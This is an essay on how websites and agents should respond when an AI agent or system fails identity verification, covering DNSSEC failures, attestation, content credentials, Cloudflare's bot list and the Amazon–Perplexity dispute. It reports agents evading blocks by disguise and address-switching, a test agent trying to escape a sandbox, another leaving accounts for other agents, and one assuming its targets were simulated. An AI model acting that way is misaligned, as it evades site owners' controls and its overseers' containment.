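A strict rule can turn one mistake by the party that makes the announcements into a failure for millions of others. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, made a routine change of signing keys. The signatures it then published disrupted access to .de names for about three hours, according to DENIC's *Final Report*. There were about 17.9 million .de domains at the time (Murphy, 2026, *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*).

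DENIC signs its records with several secure hardware devices. Its software should have created one pair of keys and loaded it into every device. Because of a programming error, it created three different pairs with the same identifying number and put one in each device. DENIC published only one of the three public keys, so only about a third of the signatures were valid. The error could appear only with more than one device, and the test system had just one.

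DENIC's monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but DENIC didn't process the alerts correctly, so nobody stepped in soon enough. The investigation found no sign of an attack.

Owners who had never used DNSSEC lost service too. A resolver that checks signatures accepts an unsigned domain only with signed proof from .de that the domain has no key on record. When the signature on that proof was invalid, the resolver could not tell an unsigned domain from one whose signatures an attacker had stripped. Resolvers that didn't check signatures kept working normally.

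Cloudflare restored service on its public resolver by configuring it to treat .de as unsigned, which removed the protection against forged answers for every .de domain. Neuteboom and colleagues explain that the company accepted the risk because the fault was widespread, publicly confirmed and affected all resolvers that check signatures. An attack that broke a single domain's signatures would not have met those conditions.

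When a failed key change took down Albania's .al domain, Cloudflare bypassed the check again. According to Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026), the resolver this time also returned a new code indicating the bypass, so users' software could distinguish answers that had passed the check from unchecked answers.

Sometimes a resolver rejects a valid answer. On 11 October 2026, the root of the internet's domain name directory began signing with a new key, which had been public for 21 months. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a year-old router that ran the maker's latest software but still trusted only the old key. It rejected correct answers, so it could not find Reddit's image servers, though Reddit's main address still worked. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers accepted the same names.

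Such cases seem to have been uncommon. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German domain-industry newsletter Domain Brief, reported isolated problems with outdated routers and servers but no major disruption.

The risk may help explain why many owners never ask for strict treatment. Domain Brief's *Nur knapp jede zehnte Registrar-Domain hat einen DS-Eintrag für DNSSEC* describes a study of 698 domains belonging to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Only 66 had the parent record that makes resolvers require signatures, even though registrars must support DNSSEC for their customers. The study counted records but did not look into the reasons, so indifference would explain the figure equally well.

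### How a verifier could report an attestation failure

Engineers working on attestation have begun to draw similar distinctions. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), an IETF draft by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues from May 2026, proposes a common format for the result that a verifier sends to a relying party. The verifier can score up to eight aspects of a system, including its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each score is a number in one of four tiers.

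| Tier | Standard values | What the verifier says about this aspect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | Nothing | −1: the verifier malfunctioned |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | It supports the system | 2: only approved programs have loaded |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | It has a concern | 33: memory contains programs it does not recognise |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The system is "explicitly untrustworthy" | 99: the cryptographic check of the evidence failed |

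A score of 0 means the evidence was insufficient for a conclusion, and the relying party should treat it as if the verifier had made no claim. A verifier malfunction has a separate value, so it need not count against the system.

Keylime might mark a newly patched server as untrusted, but under AR4SI the server would get only a warning for its unrecognised programs. AR4SI puts a system in the contraindicated tier if it has programs that the verifier knows to be bad.

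If the verifier doesn't recognise a system's hardware "but it should be recognized", the score is 97, which is contraindicated. The verifier decides what it should recognise, so this is a weaker basis for contraindicating a system than a statement from the hardware's maker. A verifier with an out-of-date list could wrongly contraindicate a new chip.

The value 99 fits the principle less well, because a failed cryptographic check is classed as contraindicated whether or not anyone has announced that valid evidence should exist. This has some justification, since attestation evidence doesn't pass through mailing lists that rewrite it, so failures with harmless causes are probably rarer than in email.

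But "explicitly untrustworthy" overstates what the check has shown. A failed signature means nobody can rely on the evidence, but the system that sent it may be sound. The verifier may have an old key, as the router did. A relying party should therefore read the number as well as the tier, because 99 means the evidence is bad, while 96 generally means something is known to be wrong with the system.

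An attacker could avoid a 99 by sending no evidence, but would still be refused, because a system qualifies only if it has all the affirming scores that the relying party requires. Silence and a failed signature therefore lead to the same refusal, and the harsher label matters only if the relying party does more than refuse.

Voit and colleagues also say that a relying party should give its reasons when it refuses a system. An honest owner could then find out whether to install an update, replace a key or complain to the verifier.

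### Valid and trusted content credentials

Software for checking content credentials separates a sound signature from a known signer. docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, part of the documentation for a C2PA programming library, lists three states:

- **Invalid:** the record does not meet the standard's basic requirements.
- **Valid:** the record is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks.
- **Trusted:** the record is valid, and the signer's certificate traces back to a trusted source.

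An image signed by an unknown hobbyist can therefore be valid without being trusted. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests* lists a separate code for this, "signingCredential.untrusted", which means only that the signer isn't on the validator's list. Other codes cover credentials that have expired or that the issuer has revoked. An editor who sees only "untrusted" could easily mistake it for a judgement of the photographer.

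"Invalid" has a similar problem, because the library may also return it when someone has switched validation off. In that case, nobody has found anything wrong with the image or its record. An image with no record gets none of the three states, since there is nothing to evaluate.

Unlike a missing record, a broken one can show an editor that the file or the record has changed since signing, so the record's statements may no longer apply. But it is weak evidence of deception. Someone who wants to pass off an altered photograph can strip the record, as a spammer can drop a DKIM signature, while an honest designer with old software may leave a broken one behind. Readers in the experiment by Feng and colleagues still lost more trust in an honest article marked "invalid" than in one marked "incomplete".

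Content credentials are also voluntary. C2PA's *Content Credentials* says that creators and publishers always control whether to include them. If a news agency announced that it signs every photograph, an unsigned picture with the agency's name would be more suspicious on the agency's website. On a social platform that removes credentials, a missing signature would mean little, because genuine copies would lack one too.

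### An agent that gives a name it can't prove

Suppose two AI agents visit an online shop. The first says it comes from a well-known maker, but its signature does not match the maker's published key. The second gives no name or signature. The maker has announced that all its agents sign every request.

In one day, the shop receives 1,000 requests that carry the maker's name, of which 980 are genuine and 20 come from impostors. All 20 impostor requests fail the check. Wrong clocks and servers that rewrite addresses cause 1 percent of the genuine requests, or about 10, to fail too. So a request that fails has about a 67 percent chance of coming from an impostor.

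An impostor isn't necessarily hostile, since some developers may borrow a famous name only so that websites don't block them. If half the impostors mean harm and all the genuine agents are harmless, the first agent has about a one in three chance of being hostile. The second agent's chance is still about 2 percent, as in the earlier example where nearly all honest agents were unsigned. The shop therefore has reason to call the first agent "distrusted" and the second "unverified".

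The answer changes if the maker signs only some of its requests, as Google does. Suppose it signs 70 percent of them. An impostor can then leave the signature off and hide among the 294 genuine requests that have none. About 6 percent of unsigned requests in the maker's name would come from impostors. A request with a broken signature is probably genuine, because a sensible impostor would not have attached one. The shop should then follow DKIM's rule and treat a request with a broken signature as unsigned.

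The shop can't tell from a published key alone whether the maker signs everything, so it doesn't know which situation it is in. The administrators who reject broken DKIM signatures have the same problem when they treat a published key as a promise to sign everything.

If shops start punishing false names, attackers will probably stop using them and give no name, like the second agent. This still helps the maker, whose reputation no longer suffers for what impostors do, but the shop faces the same attackers.

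The maker can also repeat DENIC's mistake. If it publishes the wrong key during a routine change, all 980 genuine requests fail along with the 20 false ones, and the chance that a failed request comes from an impostor drops from 67 percent to 2 percent. As with a verifier outage, the sudden failure of almost every request would reveal the mistake.

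## What should an unverified AI system be allowed to do?

A relying party can usually let an unverified AI system do things that would cause little harm even if the system were hostile, and refuse everything else. Stronger responses, such as banning the system's owner or attacking its server, require more evidence than a failed check normally provides.

Network and website operators disagree about how much access to give an unverified AI system. Some refuse every system they can't verify. Some give unverified agents a little access and ask for credentials before giving more. Others treat an agent that hides its identity as suspect and block it.

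### Refusing every system that can't prove itself

Companies used to trust most computers inside their own networks, so an intruder who got past the outer defences could often move freely between machines. *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, instead tells organisations not to trust a device merely because of where it is or who owns it. Under zero trust, a device needs approval each time it opens a session with a database or other resource. A program called the policy engine decides on each request, and other components open or block the connection.

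In a 2023 supplement, SP 800-207A, NIST extended the approach to programs that call each other across several cloud services. Each program gets its own identity. A 2025 practice guide, SP 1800-35, describes 19 example systems that NIST built with technology companies.

Under zero trust, a refusal doesn't mean that anyone suspects the device. The policy engine denies access to every device, even the chief executive's laptop, unless there is evidence to support granting it. This policy of default deny resembles "weapons free", since both permit action against anything not positively identified, but default deny only blocks a connection.

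Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies default deny to AI servers, so a phone sends no data to a server that can't attest. The phone uses these servers for AI requests that need a larger model than it can run. It first checks the servers' attestation evidence, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. To pass, a server must be running software that Apple has listed in a public log, where outside researchers can inspect it.

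This rule barely inconveniences the user, because another server can take the request. Apple also controls all the servers, so it can add new software to the log before installing it. South (2025) makes a similar observation about agents in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. Existing access standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems, but may fall short when it crosses into another's.

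### Giving unverified agents limited access

A public website would lose many honest visitors if it refused every agent it couldn't verify, so some researchers would match the required credentials to the risk. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certificates. The researchers thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people. An agent that only reads a public page would need one much less.

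South says that when an agent acts for someone, a service needs to establish that the agent is the program it claims to be, that the user is who they claim to be, and that the user has given the agent these particular permissions. At present, services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own. South wants agents to prove what the user has authorised while remaining identifiable as agents.

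An online shop could use these proofs to grade access, as in this invented example:

| What the agent wants to do | Harm if it is hostile | What the shop requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read product pages | Extra load on the site | Nothing, but it limits the number of requests |
| See a customer's past orders | Loss of private data | Proof of the agent's identity and the customer's permission |
| Buy something | Loss of money | The same, plus a spending limit set by the customer |
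| Change the account password | Loss of the whole account | Confirmation from the customer in person |

An unverified agent could still compare prices in this shop. A hobbyist who never set up a signing key would lose some features but could still use the rest of the site.

Graded access is harder to run than default deny. If a shop asks the customer for too many confirmations, the customer may start approving them without reading. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as the number of agents grows. Permission granted in advance avoids the interruptions, but it has to be broad enough to cover tasks nobody has thought of yet, and an agent that goes wrong can misuse all of it.

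Some agents also bypass the permission checks. A program that uses a shop's official interface has to present its permissions, but an agent that controls a browser clicks the same buttons as a person, so the shop may not know there is an agent to check.

Even a credential may show very little about the agent that presents it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, has allowed any program to register with a server and receive credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it creates a large number of anonymous clients. If a shop gave every registered agent more access, any program could get that access by registering.

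The right level of access can also change during a task. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Security of Internet of Agents*, recommend verifying an agent's identity again when, for example, it moves from harmless sensor data to confidential maps. They also describe a malicious agent that begins with legitimate queries to a government system and gradually starts probing for classified information. Its credentials may stay valid throughout, so they recommend monitoring its behaviour continuously and comparing it with the agent's earlier pattern.

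### Blocking agents that hide what they are

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for joining the company's list. A bot must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable program name, or a reverse lookup of its address. It must also behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests and obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner says which parts of the site bots may visit.

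Cloudflare may remove a service if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, if an attacker takes over its addresses, or if its operator leaves a security flaw unpatched. Cloudflare could remove an honest operator's service for either of the last two reasons.

Cloudflare also distinguishes bots that serve one operator from agents that many people can use. A website may trust the company behind a shopping agent but not every person who gives the agent instructions. Cloudflare is experimenting with sending websites information about the user so that they can apply their rules to the person responsible for a request.

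Cloudflare removed the AI company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after accusing it of hiding some of its crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes two crawlers. One gave Perplexity's name and made 20 to 25 million requests a day. The other presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and made another 3 to 6 million. When websites blocked the second crawler, it switched to other addresses and networks. Cloudflare also added rules to block it, Search Engine Journal reported.

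Switching addresses after a block is much stronger evidence than a missing signature, because a wrong clock or an old key wouldn't explain it. According to Cloudflare, it shows that the crawler evaded website owners' wishes. It doesn't show that the crawler was trying to damage their sites or steal from their customers.

Websites can block a bot even if it identifies itself. Cloudflare's *Block AI bots* lets website owners choose whether to block bots that build search indexes, collect training data or act for a user, and each option blocks verified bots too. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training bots and user-directed agents, but not search bots, on new customers' pages that show ads, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). This default depends on what a bot is for and whether the page has ads, so a website that uses it isn't judging whether any particular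 agent is hostile.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over blocking an AI agent concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how it works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any other browser would.
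2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as what to click next.

Moez Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (October 2025) that Perplexity's agent, Comet, was disguising itself as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify it. When Amazon put up a technical barrier that August, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got around it. Kaba argued that when agents identify themselves, a shop can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. He cited press reports that attackers could trick Comet into giving up users' data.

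Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and did not offer to add items to an existing delivery. Both complaints are about poor service rather than hostility.

Sriram and Nair (2025) reported that Perplexity replied that users have the right to choose their own AI assistants, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. EFF and four other organisations supported Perplexity in court. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF points out that Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which doesn't compare prices with other shops. EFF also warned that Amazon's argument could let websites forbid password managers and screen readers for blind users. Researchers use automated browsing too, including those who found that Airbnb hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

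On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it heard the case.

On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was the person accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

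The court ruled narrowly. It did not consider other legal claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity had moved to contract law by 21 September, when Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, saying that it did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

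By then Amazon had identified both Comet and Muse, and it objected to what they did and to how they concealed it. If Comet had signed its requests, Amazon would have known which ones to refuse, which gives Perplexity a reason not to sign them. Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. An agent's maker could agree to operate openly and still dispute that it must respect the shop's decision.

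The August ruling also separated refusing an agent from treating its maker as a criminal. Amazon could keep blocking Comet on its own site, but on these facts it could not use the hacking law to keep Comet out.

### How likely hostility must be before acting

A relying party can compare the harm it would do by acting against an honest system with the harm it would prevent by acting against a hostile one. Let p be the chance that the system is hostile. Let H be the harm that the action does to an honest system's users, and L the harm that it averts if the system is hostile. Acting does less harm on average when:

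p × L > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + L)

In the earlier example, an agent that fails the check has a 5.8 percent chance of being hostile. Suppose that refusing an honest agent does 1 unit of harm, because its user has to buy the item by hand, and that refusing a hostile one prevents 50 units. The threshold for refusal is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent, so refusal is justified. Of 1,000 agents that fail, 58 are hostile and 942 are honest. Refusing them all prevents 2,900 units of harm and causes 942.

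Now suppose that the website also considers banning the owner of every failed agent from all its services. The ban does 50 units of harm if the owner is honest and prevents 50 more than refusal alone if the agent is hostile, so the threshold is 50 ÷ 100, or 50 percent. Banning all 1,000 owners would prevent another 2,900 units of harm but cause 47,100, so the same failed check that justifies refusing an agent doesn't justify banning its owner.

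A milder response may already prevent most of the harm, so a stricter one should be credited only with the extra harm it prevents. Suppose the site could limit a failed agent to a few requests a minute, which would do 0.1 units of harm to an honest agent's user and prevent 45 of the 50 units that a hostile agent would do. Moving from the limit to a refusal would then do another 0.9 units of harm to an honest agent's user and prevent only another 5. The extra step is justified only if the probability that the agent is hostile exceeds 0.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 15 percent.

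| Response to 1,000 failed agents | Harm to honest users | Harm from hostile agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Limit | 94 | 290 | 384 |
| Refuse | 942 | 0 | 942 |

At 5.8 percent, refusal is better than doing nothing, but the limit is better than both. A website operator who considers only whether to let an agent in would overlook the limit.

Refusal also prevents less harm if attackers can get around it. If four in five hostile agents come back under a new name, refusing them prevents 10 units of harm on average instead of 50, while honest agents that accept the refusal still lose their access. The threshold then rises to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent, and refusal is no longer justified.

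For the Apple phone, H is close to zero because another server can answer, and L may be the loss of someone's private messages. If L is 10,000 times as large as H, the threshold is about 0.01 percent. Apple can therefore justify refusing a server that can't attest even if almost all such servers are harmless.

These figures are invented, and the operator of a real website would struggle to estimate any of them. The operator would also be tempted to leave out part of H, because the harm of a wrong refusal falls mostly on the agent's user and maker. A shop that counted only its own losses might set H at zero, or below zero if the agent sends customers to cheaper competitors. It would then refuse the agent no matter how unlikely hostility was. EFF's worry about Amazon concerns this kind of accounting, although Amazon also has customers' data to protect.

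### A ladder of responses

A relying party has several options between ignoring a failed check and attacking the system that failed it.

| Response | What it does to an honest system | What it needs beyond a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Causes a short delay | A chance that the cause was temporary |
| Seek other evidence | Causes a longer delay, and may reveal more about its owner | A source that fails for different reasons |
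| Limit | Slows it down or removes some features | A way to separate low-risk actions from high-risk ones |
| Isolate | Keeps it away from real data and other systems | Barriers that would hold if it were hostile |
| Refuse | Denies it the service | A chance of hostility above the threshold, and a way to try again |
| Report | May cause others to refuse it too | An accurate account of what the check found, and a way to correct it |
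| Act against | May cost its owner money, data or reputation | Evidence of harmful behaviour, the right culprit, and the authority to act |

A relying party can skip steps on the ladder. A bank can refuse a payment immediately and then ask for better evidence, because it can still make the payment a minute later, whereas a warship's crew can't take back a missile. A relying party needs no evidence to take precautions that affect nobody else, such as making an extra backup. Similarly, the crew of the USS Stark could have switched on the ship's anti-missile gun without being sure what the Iraqi pilot would do.

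Isolation can fail, as it did in OpenAI's ExploitGym test. A sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted software) that has contained only cooperative programs may not contain an agent that is trying to escape.

Reporting comes above refusal on the ladder because a mistake can affect more websites. A website that wrongly refuses an agent denies the agent's owner access to that one site, but if Cloudflare wrongly removes the agent from its list, many websites may refuse it on the same day. A careful report would state the finding, such as "the signature had expired", without labels like "malicious", so that recipients can decide how much the finding matters to them.

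The relying party has to know who is responsible before it acts against a system, and a failed check doesn't reliably show this. The name on a request may be false, and even a correct name may belong to a company whose key an attacker has stolen. One agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test left accounts behind for other agents, so a countermeasure against an account could have hit the wrong agent.

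Striking back may also be illegal. According to EFF, Congress intended the CFAA to prevent deliberate intrusion into other people's computers. A company that broke into an attacker's server to stop an attack could itself be violating that law. Suing the owner or calling the police is slower, but a court or a detective would examine the evidence before acting.

### Whether refusal amounts to distrust

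Some would object that refusing every unverified system amounts to distrusting them all. A shop that labels an honest agent "unverified" shuts it out just as it would if it had labelled the agent "malicious". If every large website follows the same policy, the agent becomes useless to its owner, even though nobody has accused it of anything. Users of GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stronger security, already have this problem with banking apps.

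Defenders of default-deny policies reply that refusing access is reversible and isn't an accusation. A locked office door keeps out employees who forgot their passes, and they don't usually take it as an insult. The company lets them in once they show a pass, and keeps no record that would count against them elsewhere. By contrast, a person labelled a burglar would have trouble getting into other buildings too.

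The reply is good when the owner has a realistic way to get verified. If that takes ten minutes and a free signing key, a refusal is mostly an inconvenience. If the relying party recognises only a few suppliers and won't consider others, the system stays unverified permanently, and refusal does the same damage as distrust. A small agent may be in this position even if it signs every request. Agent Community, a critic of Cloudflare's list, reports that an operator must reach a minimum traffic volume and that Cloudflare drops an agent whose traffic goes quiet. According to Cloudflare's instructions, its dashboard doesn't show why it rejected an application, though operators can ask its support staff.

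Some refusals can't be reversed in time either. If an agent is refused on Monday for lack of credentials and gets them on Tuesday, the cheap flight it was trying to buy may already have sold out. This is a reason to assign H a larger value for urgent requests, and to offer the user another route, such as confirming the purchase in person.

The wording of a refusal also matters. Amazon told Muse users that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had identified Muse and decided to exclude it, so the message fairly described Amazon's position. The same message would be wrong for an agent that had only failed a signature check, because nobody would yet know whose agent it was. "We could not verify this agent" would be accurate and suggest to an honest owner what to fix.

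Website owners can also reasonably claim the right to turn away visitors without proving them dangerous. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that owners need this power to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more of it than they should. He sees trade-offs and no easy answer.

### When agents judge one another

Many of these decisions will involve no person on either side. One company's purchasing agent might ask another company's sales agent for a quote, and each would check the other's credentials before replying. Software can do this thousands of times an hour, so a mistake in a shared rule will produce thousands of wrong refusals before anyone notices.

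Two agents can also escalate one harmless failure into a conflict. Suppose the sales agent's key has expired, so the purchasing agent refuses the connection and stops replying. The sales agent then sends its own challenge, gets no answer, and marks the purchasing agent as unverified too. If both agents may only refuse connections, they block each other and the sale is lost. But if both may take countermeasures, the sales agent's first one is a real attack, which gives the purchasing agent evidence of hostility that it didn't have before.

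Shared reports can make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example, a failed check with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised an agent's chance of being hostile from 2 to 5.8 percent. Suppose five other agents hear about the failure and each report it to a sixth. If the sixth treats the reports as five independent checks, it multiplies the odds of hostility by 3 five times, from 1:49 to 243:49, and concludes that the chance of hostility is 83 percent. Under a rule that bans agents above 50 percent, the agent that failed the check would be banned. But the five reports describe the same failure, so the correct figure is still 5.8 percent. The sixth agent could avoid this error if each report identified the check it came from.

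An attacker could also produce such reports on purpose. Wang, Pan and colleagues describe an adversary that registers thousands of fake agents with forged credentials and outvotes the real ones. If agents voted on whom to exclude, the fake ones could exclude an honest competitor. Counting votes only from agents with costly credentials would make this harder, but small operators would lose their votes too.

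AI agents may also misjudge what they are dealing with. In tests, Mythos 5 often assumed without good reason that its targets were simulated. An agent with permission to attack hostile systems could err in the opposite direction and mistake an honest system for a hostile one.

It would be more practical for an owner to divide the ladder of responses between agents and people than to require a person's approval for every decision. A person who had to approve everything would soon face the volume of requests that South warns about and start approving them automatically. Agents could ask again, limit, isolate and refuse on their own, because their owners can reverse these steps. A person would have to approve any report that might lead others to exclude a system, and any action against it. Commanders make a similar division when they let junior officers launch fighters but keep the decision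 to shoot.

The defending agent can already refuse or isolate another agent without asking a person, and this is the quickest way to stop a hostile agent, which could copy a database in seconds. Speed is also the main argument for letting the defending agent take countermeasures without approval, but these would seldom prevent much more damage in the few minutes it takes to reach someone. They might if the attack were also spreading through other companies' systems.

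## What changes when identification becomes compulsory?

When everyone has a duty to answer, silence is stronger evidence of hostility, because fewer honest parties stay silent. Silence also breaks a rule, so an authority can punish it without showing that anyone meant harm. A pilot who enters busy airspace without the required transponder has broken a rule, but is far more likely to be careless than hostile.

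Suppose a law requires AI agents to sign their web requests. If it cuts the number of honest agents that fail in the earlier example of 10,000 agents from 2,940 to 294, and the same 180 hostile agents still fail, the chance that a failed agent is hostile rises from 5.8 percent to 38 percent. All 474 agents that still fail may be in breach, but most belong to people who haven't heard of the law, object to it or have a clock that is wrong. A small fine might be appropriate for them, but treating all 474 agents as attackers would be wrong in most cases.

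### How browsers made encryption normal

Web encryption is a good example of a check that became nearly universal. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, stops outsiders from reading or changing a page on its way to the reader. The website also presents a certificate so the browser can confirm it has reached the holder of that web address. For years, browsers marked only encrypted pages, with a padlock, so an unencrypted page looked normal.

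Google's Chrome browser reversed this in stages. Chrome 56 began the change in January 2017 with warnings on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, according to VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July*. Schechter (2018) announced in *A secure web is here to stay* that Chrome would label every HTTP page "Not secure" from July of that year. The label arrived with Chrome 68 on 24 July. That September, Chrome stopped displaying the word "Secure" on encrypted pages, since users could now take encryption for granted.

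AlternativeTo's *Google Chrome now labels non-HTTPS sites as not secure* repeats the figures Google gave at the launch:

| Measure | Earlier figure | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome traffic on Android protected by HTTPS | 42% | 76% |
| Chrome traffic on ChromeOS protected by HTTPS | 67% | 85% |
| Top 100 websites using HTTPS by default | 37 | 83 |

All of this growth came before the full label, when Chrome was warning about only some pages, so the figures can't show what the full label added. The announcement probably did lead some owners to act sooner.

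Google had also slightly favoured HTTPS sites in its search rankings since 2014, which *Google chrome unencrypted not secure* calls a significant incentive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, had been issuing free certificates since 2015, so a hobbyist could comply without paying. DigiCert, which sells certificates and so has an interest in sharing the credit, says that even a company of Google's size could not have moved the web to HTTPS alone.

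Many harmless sites still got the "Not secure" label. Duo Security's *Google Marks Popular Sites as Not Secure for Using HTTP* reports that about 73 percent of page loads worldwide were encrypted by then, yet more than half of the million most popular websites would be given the label. Both figures can be true because the busiest sites had switched to encryption first.

The wording was fair to sites that hadn't switched, because it described the connection, not the owner's character. Chrome still loaded the page, and the owner could remove the label by installing a certificate, without asking Google. As with a signed web request, though, a valid certificate doesn't show that the owner is honest.

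### The browser check that Google withdrew

Five years later, Google proposed a check on visitors instead of websites, and the reaction was very different. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) describes how a website could check whether a visitor's browser was running on a trustworthy device. The browser would pass the website's request to an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, which would examine the device and sign a verdict. The browser would then send the verdict to the website.

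According to 9to5Google, Google's intended uses included detecting fake engagement on social media, bulk account creation, cheating in web games and attempts to guess passwords. These are real problems, and websites had few reliable ways to deal with them.

Critics called the scheme digital rights management (DRM) for the open web, comparing it to the locks film companies put on their files. They feared that once most visitors could supply a verdict, websites would turn away those who couldn't. Someone with an unusual browser or a home-built operating system would need an attester's approval to read the news or use a bank. If every large website refused visitors who didn't attest, the effect would have been much the same as a law requiring it.

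Google replied that it wanted to fight abuse while protecting privacy. *Intent to Prototype*, its notice to other browser developers, said that Google expected websites to analyse the verdicts in aggregate, looking for patterns across many visitors instead of turning individuals away. The engineers also considered making a small share of browsers withhold the verdict on purpose. If 5 percent of the 9,800 honest visitors in the earlier example stayed silent, a website that refused every silent browser would lose 490 of them. This would have kept silence common enough among honest visitors to protect people who could not attest, but only for as long as Google left the measure on.

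The critics were not persuaded. *Google bins integrity API* (2023) reports that the engineers limited comments on the project's page and that public development stopped. Google (2023) announced on 2 November that its Chrome team was "no longer" considering the proposal, and the team removed the code. Google kept a narrower version for web pages embedded in Android apps, aimed mainly at companies that supply video and other media.

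Both schemes relied on pressure from a dominant browser, so that pressure alone doesn't explain why one succeeded. A website owner could get a certificate from many issuers, whatever software the site ran, while a browser user would have depended on whoever controlled the platform. The check would also have covered the user's whole device, which is much more to submit for approval than a web address.

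### Laws on marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed identification duties since 2 August 2026. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it clearly. The same applies to AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, unless the tool only helps with standard editing.

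The Commission published the code of practice on 10 June, less than two months before the duties began. It has one part for companies that provide AI systems and another for those that use them. Companies must meet the duties but don't have to follow the code. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026), so a company that ignores it may have to explain what it did instead.

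California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. The National Law Review reports that state lawmakers had delayed it from January to match the European timetable. The act covers images, video and audio, but not text. For now, it applies to providers whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These providers must put a hidden marker in all covered content, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that detects content made by their own systems.

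TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that more duties begin on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and websites that host AI models, and on 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders. The platforms will have to look for provenance data in what people post and show it to users. This should help with credentials that disappear on upload, since until now nobody had a legal duty to read them.

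These laws require AI content to be marked, so a missing mark makes an image look more authentic, whereas silence in response to an IFF challenge makes an aircraft look less friendly. Suppose an editor receives 500 AI-generated images and 500 photographs, and none of the photographs carries an AI mark. If 20 percent of the AI images keep a readable mark, 400 of the 900 unmarked images are AI-generated, or 44 percent. If the law raises the share of AI images with a readable mark to 90 percent, 50 of the 550 unmarked images are AI-generated, or 9 percent.

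The editor is right to trust unmarked images more in the second case. But this also helps a forger who strips the mark, because the forged image joins a group that people now have good reason to believe. The forger's advantage grows as more honest companies obey the law. Forgers probably account for fewer than half of the 50 unmarked AI images. Others will have lost their marks in a screenshot or come from small developers whom the law doesn't cover.

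### Locating exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules by buying chips through other countries. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

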